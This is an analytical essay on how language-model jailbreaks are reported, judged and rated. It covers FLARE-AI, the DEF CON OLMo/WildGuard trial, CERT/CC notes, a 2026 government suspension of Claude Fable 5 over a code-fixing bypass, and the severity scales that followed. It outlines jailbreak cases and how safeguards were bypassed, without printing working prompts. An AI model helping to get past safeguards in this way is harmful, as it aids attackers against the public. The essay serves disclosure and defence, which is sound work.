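Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The CVE rules use similar wording but cover only security policy. Under the wider definition, case B, where one prompt unlocks detailed harmful help across many questions, is clearly a flaw. Case A, where a user gets a chatbot to be rude, could be one too, so the centre would still need a way to sort serious reports from trivial ones.

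*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how the centre could use tags to route reports to recipients who subscribe to them. Meta might follow the tag for its model Llama 3.3, while a government agency might follow all reports about effects on cybersecurity. If the finder in case B tagged five models, all five developers would get the report. A sixth developer, whose model the finder had not tested, would see it only if it followed a broader tag.

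FLARE-AI, an open-source form that Longpre and colleagues built, does part of this job. It begins with questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The rest of the form has as few as six compulsory fields, plus optional ones for more detail. The finder can download the finished report or have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases.

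Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports. Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting flaws they had already found, and their comments improved the form. But nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### A flaw report for case B

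Suppose the finder in case B has permission to test and discovers that the prompt works on five companies' chatbots. The report below is invented, but most of its fields come from FLARE-AI.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Name and email address for follow-up questions |
| Systems affected | Chatbots A to E, with the model version, the app or interface used and the country for each |
| Has it already caused harm? | Not as far as the finder knows |
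| Could someone use it maliciously? | Yes |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No |
| Description | One prompt gets detailed answers to harmful questions on several subjects |
| Expected behaviour | The model should refuse; each developer's usage policy forbids this kind of help |
| Evidence | 50 questions, five attempts each: 220 of 250 attempts succeeded on chatbot A and 140 of 250 on chatbot E. Results for every question and chatbot attached, including failures |
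| Severity | High; the likely victims are people outside the product |
| How to reproduce it | Prompt sent separately and securely to the five developers; harmful answers redacted |
| Already reported to | Developers A and B, three weeks ago; no reply from B |
| Plans to publish | Success rates after 60 days; prompt withheld while it still works |

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which version and product a flaw affects, because they offer the same model in many ways. Most existing reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave it to the finder to add these details. Recipients of reports also said that knowing about publication plans helps them decide what to handle first, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms ask whether the finder has published the flaw or soon will.

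The instructions for reproducing a flaw cause the most difficulty, because for a jailbreak they may be the whole exploit. FLARE-AI is therefore designed to send the full technical details to developers and only the public information to incident databases.

### Letting someone else judge the flaw

Under current programmes, the developer that receives a report also decides whether it describes a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes letting the finder appeal that decision. It defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, so the developer would first have to publish a detailed model card, a document describing the model's purpose and known limits.

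The finder would then submit sample inputs and outputs and explain how they contradict the card. The developer would check that the samples supported the claim and decide whether the behaviour broke a promise in the card. If it rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data. The developer would keep the samples from accepted reports and rerun them on later versions, because a repaired flaw can return.

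Cattell and colleagues expect models to make some mistakes, so a single bad answer usually proves little. They compare this to a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is not very useful but a report of an easy way past the filter is. By the same reasoning, many narrow jailbreaks are less useful to report than the universal one in case B.

This proposal is weak because the developer writes the card. In one of the paper's example scope statements, a language model has no protections and prompt injections are out of scope. A developer could similarly list jailbreaks as a known problem it does not expect to solve within a year, and the panel would have little basis for overruling it. The panel can consider common uses that the card leaves out, but this is meant for unplanned uses, and making a weapon is a use the developer has already forbidden. Even so, customers could at least see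 from a card that excluded jailbreaks that the developer was not promising to prevent them.

### The OLMo trial

Cattell and colleagues helped organise a public trial of these ideas in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 people took part over two days, testing OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a model that screens for harmful content. The organisers deliberately made claims in the model card that OLMo could not meet. Participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

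Judges from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, considered whether each flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether the flaw contradicted the card. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide their failed attempts. Judges checked each report quickly and studied only those that passed. They sent most reports back at the quick check, usually because the report gave one example of a known type of failure and no evidence that it was systematic.

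During the first day, the judges introduced $50 rewards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 rewards for systematic flaws. They received so many single-prompt jailbreaks that they stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day. After that, a jailbreak could compete only for the $500 reward, which required demonstrating a more general failure. This supports Google's worry about an endless supply of jailbreaks, but it also shows that a stricter test can deal with the volume.

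One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single prompts and again when they ended the small rewards for jailbreaks. He later showed that he could bypass WildGuard systematically, and earned $2,350 in all, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that companies recognise some single examples but limit how many they reward.

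The organisers had only three months to prepare and had to combine four pieces of software. Participants had no built-in way to label answers as harmful or harmless, so they explained their labels in free text. Because the organisers had given little guidance on what a good report looked like, the judges spent much of their time helping people write one. Some reports also required specialist knowledge, for example to tell whether a chemical formula was for a dangerous substance.

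A more serious problem was that WildGuard's settings were more permissive than the judges expected. When it detected a harmful request, it told OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer itself, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants did not know this, and many of their reports reflected it, so the trial may have made WildGuard look weaker than it was. OpenAI says jailbreaks are not discrete bugs, but the judges found this specific, fixable fault only because they were processing jailbreak reports.

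Accepted reports led to changes in OLMo's documentation. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, so the judges added a warning against using it for that purpose. The warning helps honest users but would do nothing in case B, where the user wants the harmful answer. The jailbreaks participants found were also meant to help improve the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

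The trial was a weaker test of independent judgement. Volunteers helped participants argue their case, but according to McGregor and colleagues, a panel representing OLMo's own safety programme made the decisions.

### Channels that already exist

The main existing channels differ in whom they serve, and none was built mainly to get jailbreaks repaired across the industry.

| Channel | Who may report | Who sees the report | Must anyone act? | Use for jailbreaks |
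|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Anyone, including anonymously | CERT/CC and affected vendors; the public if it issues a note | No | Two notes in early 2025, covering three jailbreaks |
| CVE catalogue | Anyone may ask; the vendor normally decides first | The public, once a number is published | No | No number on either CERT/CC note |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Anyone willing to be identified | 0DIN and affected vendors | No | Part of its purpose; the FLARE-AI survey did not count reports |
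| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Other members | Sharing is voluntary | Little public evidence |
| US clearinghouse | AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure | Participants and federal agencies | Participation is voluntary | Set up for software vulnerabilities |

CERT/CC comes closest to what the finder in case B needs. Its first jailbreak note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), shows what a coordinator can add. The team notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and reproduced the jailbreak itself, finding that ChatGPT would remove the prompt for breaking the rules and then answer it anyway. CERT/CC published the note 45 days after notifying OpenAI, which had by then mitigated the jailbreak and thanked the finder.

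Coordination on the April note went less smoothly. CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March 2025 and Meta on 18 March, but it did not notify X, the company it listed for Grok, until 8 April, 17 days before publication. The note says that various vendors made statements and changed their services, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The note accordingly marks DeepSeek as not affected by the first jailbreak, although it also lists DeepSeek's chatbot among those the jailbreak worked on.

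Whether a jailbreak can receive a CVE number remains unsettled because the rules allow arguments on both sides, so past decisions are a useful guide. Cattell and colleagues describe two early machine learning cases. A flaw in a product from the security company Proofpoint, which could help an attacker build a copy of its model, received a CVE number, and the remedy was to reveal less information. A way to get malware past an antivirus product from Cylance received a CERT/CC note but no CVE number. The Cylance case is more like a jailbreak, because both involve getting something harmful past a classifier.

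Hosted models add a practical difficulty because users can't see which version they are using, and nobody can reproduce a flaw after the vendor fixes it. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy, so a ChatGPT jailbreak is unlikely to get a CVE number unless the company changes that policy. CERT/CC's own note numbers are a partial substitute.

0DIN is Mozilla's bug bounty for AI systems. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, it is the only bounty that accepts reports about any company's models. It also coordinates with the affected vendors. This could let the finder in case B get paid without first persuading a developer that jailbreaks deserve a reward. The finder should check who else would receive the prompt, since a buyer that doesn't own the model can't fix the model.

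In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In principle, a jailbreak reported to one member could then reach the others without further work by the finder. But the finder can't submit a report to this exchange or check what happened to it, and developers outside the Forum don't benefit.

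The newest of these channels comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that choose to take part. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, found few details in the order about how the clearinghouse would work. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order does not require safety tests of advanced models.

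Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists the clearinghouse's tasks: coordinating scans for software vulnerabilities, discovering and validating them, and organising repairs and patch distribution. A jailbreak of a hosted model fits these tasks poorly, because customers have no patch to install. The clearinghouse might help repair flaws found with a jailbroken model, but that would not fix the jailbreak.

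### Leaks, duplicates and vendors that ignore reports

Sending a jailbreak to more people makes a leak more likely. If eight recipients each had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking the prompt, the chance of at least one leak would be about 15 per cent. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unrepaired flaws would also attract attackers, so FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally and lets the finder choose the recipients.

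A finder who emailed the same eight companies separately would run much the same risk, so a centre adds danger mainly when it sends the prompt to people who don't need it. It could limit this by giving agencies and databases a summary and sending the prompt only to developers whose models are vulnerable. To identify them, the centre would need staff who could test models themselves, as CERT/CC did with ChatGPT.

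A shared form could also multiply poor reports. If eight companies each spend an hour on a worthless report that took minutes to write, they lose a full working day between them. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that slightly altered versions of the same prompt could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings. McGregor and colleagues recommend favouring people with a record of good reports, although this could disadvantage newcomers. It would be better for the centre to reproduce each jailbreak once before forwarding it, which would save the companies work but require a budget for specialists.

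A new channel could also become one more form for reporters to fill in. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to connect existing systems by converting its reports into the formats they use. This helps only if recipients accept those reports in place of their own forms, and smaller developers may lack the staff to set that up.

None of these bodies can make a developer fix a jailbreak, and this is the hardest objection to answer. CERT/CC could publish its April note without the companies' statements, but it could not compel them to reply. Conventional vulnerability disclosure has much the same limitation and relies on publicity instead. A public note from a neutral body may carry more weight than a post by the finder, especially if the body's staff have confirmed that the jailbreak works.

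Governments could go further by requiring developers to acknowledge and assess reports from a recognised centre. Longpre and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and other policies are beginning to require reports of AI incidents. These requirements may not cover a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone, and FLARE-AI does not prepare submissions for regulators. For now, the finder in case B would do best to report to CERT/CC as well as to each developer, and to tell all of them who else has the prompt.

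## Rating how serious a jailbreak is: the Claude Fable 5 suspension and the scales that followed

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a new model because of one reported jailbreak. Officials thought the jailbreak was dangerous and Anthropic thought it was minor, but the industry had no agreed scale for rating how serious it was. By November, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum had each published a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

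### How the Amazon report reached officials

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. At worst, a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards could therefore have given the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

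Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Politico reported that Amazon raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that governments quite often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

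Fortune (2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, discussed the finding in a phone call with the White House. He was one of several technology leaders who contacted officials that week, according to a Reuters source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* cites Axios reporting that at least five other companies contacted officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. The companies may all have been passing on the same finding, since Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

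The report therefore reached the government through executives, outside any public disclosure programme. It is unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic first. Jailbreaks that other people claimed publicly are not known to have influenced the decision. Pliny the Liberator, for example, announced his universal jailbreak on 24 July, more than three weeks after the episode ended.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called a meeting of top White House officials, who tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours on these talks, but a source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that the caller did not explain.

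The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It imposed export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and barred every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

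### Was the bypass dangerous?

Anthropic published its case the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It had received only verbal evidence from the government but had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could release almost nothing new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

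Officials rejected this assessment and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to a source quoted by Fortune (2026). David Sacks, the administration's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government had identified the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when Amodei refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that Sacks has repeatedly clashed with Anthropic. Sacks denied that the order was related to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

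The partner's credibility is a good reason to investigate a report, but it doesn't establish how much the jailbreak would help an attacker. Evidence that attackers were already using it would have been more persuasive. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group of using the same method, though the reason for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with it and that it blocks access from inside China.

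Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and considered the government's response wildly disproportionate. She summarised the technique as "Fix this code" and described it as something defenders do rather than a jailbreak. Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation, criticised the breadth of the order, pointing out that it stopped even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research.

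Moussouris is an experienced judge of vulnerability reports, but the simplicity of the prompt doesn't show that it was harmless. Defenders and attackers both need to find flaws, and both can easily make a three-word request. Her argument works only if the answers give attackers little they couldn't already get.

Anthropic's later tests support her on that point. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested whether eight models could produce the exploit demonstration, and all of them could, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. These are Anthropic's own results, but outsiders with Amazon's report could repeat the tests.

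The tests show that Fable 5's answers in Amazon's examples were unremarkable, but they don't show what the same prompt would have produced on harder code. Anthropic says the underlying model is better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If "fix this code" also got it to reveal a flaw that no other model could find, the jailbreak would be much more serious than Amazon's examples suggest. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any such capability. A convincing check would be to run the prompt on code containing flaws that Mythos 5 can find but weaker models can't.

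Anthropic's description of the behaviour as routine defensive work is also hard to reconcile with its own list of what Fable 5 should refuse. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It treats fixing simple flaws as benign and finding flaws that other models can find as low risk, but it treats exploit development as high risk and intends to block it. The one exploit in Amazon's report therefore seems to be something Anthropic meant Fable 5 to refuse, even if any of eight other models would have written it.

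### How the suspension ended

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new safety classifier to block the reported behaviour. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress", according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

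Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer.

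According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The same department had imposed the controls. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were that strong, the case for an immediate recall looks weaker, although a safeguard can be strong overall and still have a serious flaw.

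Anthropic fixed the jailbreak within 18 days by training a new classifier, even though it considered the jailbreak minor. This is further evidence against the claim that developers can't fix individual jailbreaks. But the new classifier also led to more refusals for honest users, and a company that did this for every minor finding would soon have a model of little use to programmers.

### Anthropic's draft scale

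When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic said the industry had no objective way to describe a jailbreak's severity, which left developers unsure what to fix first and governments unsure when to act. It had begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposed scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS, the standard score for software flaws, and argues that AI developers have reached a conclusion vulnerability managers reached years ago.

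Anthropic had published the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale by 3 July, when SecurityBrief UK reported on it. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (Informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so two Low findings don't add up to a Medium one.

Evaluators give a jailbreak points on four axes:

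- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
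- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. A prompt that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public, or so obvious that it might as well be, gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

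Adding the four scores gives the initial level. Capability gain is scored first, and if it is 0, the scoring stops and the finding is rated Informational, however easy or well known the technique is.

Evaluators can raise the initial level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if it combines dangerously with other unrepaired findings, or if the developer has no quick way to mitigate it. OpenAI's safety bounty, by contrast, can reward an unlisted flaw only if there are discrete steps to repair it, so a jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix could get a higher severity rating from Anthropic but no money from OpenAI.

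### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cyber jailbreaks. Its four components closely resemble Anthropic's. Kumari lists them as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December.

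The main differences are in the scoring. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that each component gets a score from 0 to 3, and that capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. The ceiling prevents an obvious trick that gives attackers very little from getting a high rating because it is easy to use, while the floor prevents a very powerful jailbreak from getting a low rating because it is hard to find.

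The Forum's members in June were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its director, Meserole (2026). The body that wrote the framework therefore includes both the company that reported the Fable 5 bypass and the company that disputed its severity. This may help the framework win acceptance, because the members had to reconcile different interests. But SpaceXAI and Moonshot, whose models' safeguards have performed badly in outside tests, were not members.

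### Two jailbreaks on both scales

The table applies both scales to the Amazon finding, assuming Anthropic's test results are correct, and to a hypothetical universal cyber jailbreak. The hypothetical jailbreak works on the first try, provides expert-level help, unavailable from any other tool, with many kinds of attack, and is known only to the researcher who reported it. The scores are illustrative, and the table uses words instead of numbers where evaluators would have to use their judgement.

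| Component | Amazon finding | Universal cyber jailbreak, reported privately |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 on both scales | 4 on Anthropic's scale; 3 on the Forum's |
| Breadth or scope | Not needed on Anthropic's scale; low on the Forum's | Highest score on both |
| Ease of use | Not needed on Anthropic's scale; high on the Forum's | Highest score on both |
| Ease of discovery | Not needed on Anthropic's scale; high on the Forum's | 0 on Anthropic's scale; low on the Forum's |
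| Overall | Informational (CJS-0); bottom of the Forum's scale | Probably High or Critical; at or near the top of the Forum's scale |

If the researcher published the universal jailbreak, it would get full marks on all four of Anthropic's axes and become Critical. Publication would give many more attackers access to the prompt without changing the model. The scale therefore measures the current danger, which helps a team decide how fast to respond.

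The Amazon finding's rating depends almost entirely on its score for capability gain. If an evaluator sided with the officials and gave it 1 point instead of 0, the other three axes on Anthropic's scale would also count. The prompt revealed several vulnerabilities, so it would probably score something for breadth. It would score highly on the last two axes because it took little skill to use and "fix this code" is such an obvious request that it might as well be public. The one-point change could therefore raise the total by many points and move the finding up several levels.

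The Forum's approach avoids most of that jump. If capability gain sets the highest rating a finding can get as well as the lowest, a finding that gives attackers only slight help should stay near the bottom of the scale even when anyone can use it. This seems the better design, since people will often disagree about whether a jailbreak gives a little extra help or none, and whether a company wakes its engineers at night shouldn't depend on so small a difference.

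Neither scale would have settled the dispute in June, because the two sides disagreed about capability gain itself. But with a scale, they would have known what evidence to look for. Officials could have asked Anthropic which other models could produce the same results, and Anthropic could have asked officials which capability they thought was new. Answering either question properly would have taken more than 90 minutes, although a preliminary test of one weaker model might have been possible in that time.

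### Who assigns the score

Anthropic's draft doesn't require an independent evaluator, so a developer could rate jailbreaks of its own model. The developer usually has the best access to the evidence, including the conversation logs and the classifiers, but it also has an interest in low ratings, which might spare it a costly repair or an argument with the government. The person who finds a jailbreak has an interest in a high rating, which brings attention and perhaps money.

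Software vendors and researchers have the same conflict over CVSS scores. Microsoft and NIST disagreed about the severity of the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot, but because both published their reasoning, outsiders can see where they differed. Developers could let outsiders examine a jailbreak rating in the same way, without revealing the prompt, by publishing the score for each axis, the models used for comparison and the date.

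Somebody other than the developer should check the severity score of any finding that might lead a government to restrict a model. CAISI could do this for American models, since it has already tested Fable 5's safeguards, but it belongs to the department that would impose export controls. An evaluator independent of both the company and the government would be more convincing, if it had specialists and secure access to the jailbreak.

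### A moving baseline

Both scales compare a jailbroken model with whatever else is available, so the same jailbreak can get different ratings at different times. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model discover Log4Shell when no other tool could. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the finding is Informational, because every vulnerability scanner detects it.

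This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it makes a rating almost meaningless without a date. A High rating could become outdated within months, especially if an open-weight model with similar abilities came out, so a company that wants accurate ratings has to repeat its comparisons as new models appear.

Anthropic's draft doesn't fully settle which tools belong in the baseline. It includes other widely available AI models, but some of these may have safeguards that block the task in question, and those safeguards may be easy to bypass. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports 448 distinct universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 249 of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

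Suppose a jailbreak of Fable 5 gives an attacker something they could also get from Gemini with a different jailbreak that costs about $300. If the baseline includes jailbroken models, the Fable 5 jailbreak adds little and scores near 0. That score accurately reflects the attacker's options, but two developers could each rate a jailbreak of their own model as harmless because the other's model can be jailbroken to give the same thing, and neither would fix theirs.

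A better rule would count what people can get from other models without a jailbreak, and record separately what they can get with one. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 would still hold under this stricter rule, because the company says other models found Amazon's vulnerabilities without a jailbreak.

### What a zero leaves out

A score of 0 for capability gain means that the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers already have, not that the answers are harmless. Someone who uses a jailbroken model to find Log4Shell on a hospital's old server could still do great damage, even though a free scanner would have found it too. The word "Informational" could mislead a reader who doesn't know this, such as a journalist or an official.

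A finding that scores 0 can also be worth fixing. It might show that a classifier misses a certain way of phrasing requests, which someone could later use for something worse. Anthropic evidently saw some value in fixing the Amazon finding, though the government was putting considerable pressure on it to do so.

Kumari reports that Microsoft suggests judging severity by an incident's consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access or set off automated actions, and not by the technique alone. This matters most for agents. A jailbroken model connected to a company's customer records might do serious harm with abilities that every other model has. Anthropic's four axes don't cover what the model is connected to, so a team protecting such an agent would also need a conventional security rating.

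Both scales also cover only cyber misuse. In case B, where one prompt unlocks detailed harmful help across many questions, evaluators could rate only the answers about cyberattacks. A jailbreak that helped with biological weapons would get no rating. Anthropic's cyber classifiers exclude fraud and scams, unless they involve malware or something similar.

Capability gain would also be a useful measure in biology, and one way to estimate it is the UK AI Security Institute's comparison between people with AI models and people with only the internet. Ease of weaponization would be harder to adapt, because a cyber jailbreak can produce code that runs immediately, while someone with a biological protocol still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. A shared scale would have to account for these extra requirements without rating every biological jailbreak as safe.

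0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for AI systems, already has a broader score. Its *Quantifying the Unruly* introduced the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), also inspired by CVSS. By March 2026, JEF covered subjects such as illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright violations (Thal, *JEF Framework Expansion*, 2026). For each subject, a module scores from 0 to 100 how much prohibited content the model's answer contains, and these scores feed into an overall score from 0 to 10.

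This is easier to automate than Anthropic's approach, but it measures something different. A model that recited a chemistry textbook might score highly for content without telling an attacker anything new. The rubric in Anthropic's first classifier test had a similar weakness.

### The HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when it redeployed the model. Anyone can use the channel without signing a non-disclosure agreement and can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, but Anthropic does not pay for reports. The channel is separate from the company's public bug bounty and from its private, paid bounty for biology.

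The draft scale is meant to guide how quickly Anthropic responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, which should help staff check reports that arrive promptly. Other developers promise less about jailbreaks, but Anthropic's most specific promise applies only to the most severe ones.

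The finder in case B could use this channel for the cyber part of the discovery, but publication is difficult because the prompt also unlocks other subjects. Anthropic might agree to publication once it had fixed the cyber problem, but the same prompt could still get answers about biology. If the finder had also joined the private biology programme, that programme's confidentiality rules would cover the jailbreak too. The finder should therefore tell Anthropic about every subject the prompt affects and get a single written agreement about publication.

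A report sent through HackerOne may also reach the government. Anthropic has promised to notify officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks, to share its new safeguards for independent testing, and to take part in the federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A finder who cares who sees the prompt should ask what Anthropic will pass on, since officials may need to know that a jailbreak exists without needing the working prompt.

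### Reporting to a government directly

A government can compel a developer to act, which no coordinating body can do. This might help when a developer ignores reports, as SpaceXAI apparently ignored Barton-Cooper's email about chemical weapons. Contacting a government would make sense if the jailbreak poses a serious danger to the public and the developer has had a reasonable chance to respond, or if attackers are already using the jailbreak.

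The Fable 5 episode also shows the drawbacks. The order cut off every user for more than two weeks, including people who relied on the model to repair their own software, and it covered Mythos 5 even though the bypass Amazon had reported was of Fable 5's safeguards. Export controls are a poor fit for jailbreaks because they are designed to keep technology from foreigners, and an American can misuse a jailbreak just as easily. In this case they became a general ban only because Anthropic couldn't tell who its users were.

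Companies may also report one another's jailbreaks for commercial reasons. Amazon and the other Forum members all develop AI models themselves. There is no evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith, and the government may have asked for its opinion. But almost every model has a narrow jailbreak that a competitor could find, so officials need a way to tell which reports matter.

Before restricting a model, officials could ask for a written report, a provisional rating with the evidence for each score, and the developer's reply. An independent evaluator could then check capability gain by giving the same task to several weaker models. In an emergency, officials might have to act first, but they could still explain the threat to the developer. The developer might then be able to block the technique without shutting down the model.

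### Whether ratings could bring jailbreaks into scope

A rating scale could remove one reason for excluding jailbreaks from bug bounties, Google's complaint that their impact is hard to assess. With an agreed scale, a company could accept only jailbreaks rated High or above and reject the rest without a long argument. The jailbreak in case A, which makes a chatbot rude, would get no rating. The universal cyber jailbreak would qualify for a bounty, but the Amazon finding would not if the evaluator accepted Anthropic's tests.

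0DIN uses its score to standardise how it triages and discloses the reports its bounty receives. This shows that a bounty can use jailbreak ratings in practice, but not that the ratings match the real danger. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote a detailed scale but still pays nothing through its cyber channel.

Anthropic's scale would need changes before a bounty program could use it to set rewards. A jailbreak that its finder keeps confidential scores 0 for discoverability, so paying by total score would reward the most responsible finder less than someone who leaked the prompt. A bounty program should either drop that axis or measure how hard the technique was to find and pay more for difficulty. Otherwise it would pay most for jailbreaks the developer could easily have found itself.

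The scales also don't help staff identify duplicates or determine whether a jailbreak has a discrete fix, which OpenAI requires for its case-by-case rewards. Checking capability gain could add to triage work, because staff would have to test other models as well as their own.

A company could limit that work by asking finders to do the first comparison. A finder would put the same questions to two or three other models and submit their answers, and staff would check only the reports in which the jailbroken model did clearly better. This would take the finder some time and might breach the other companies' terms if the finder bypassed their safeguards too. Asking the other models without a jailbreak would avoid that problem and would also fit the stricter baseline.
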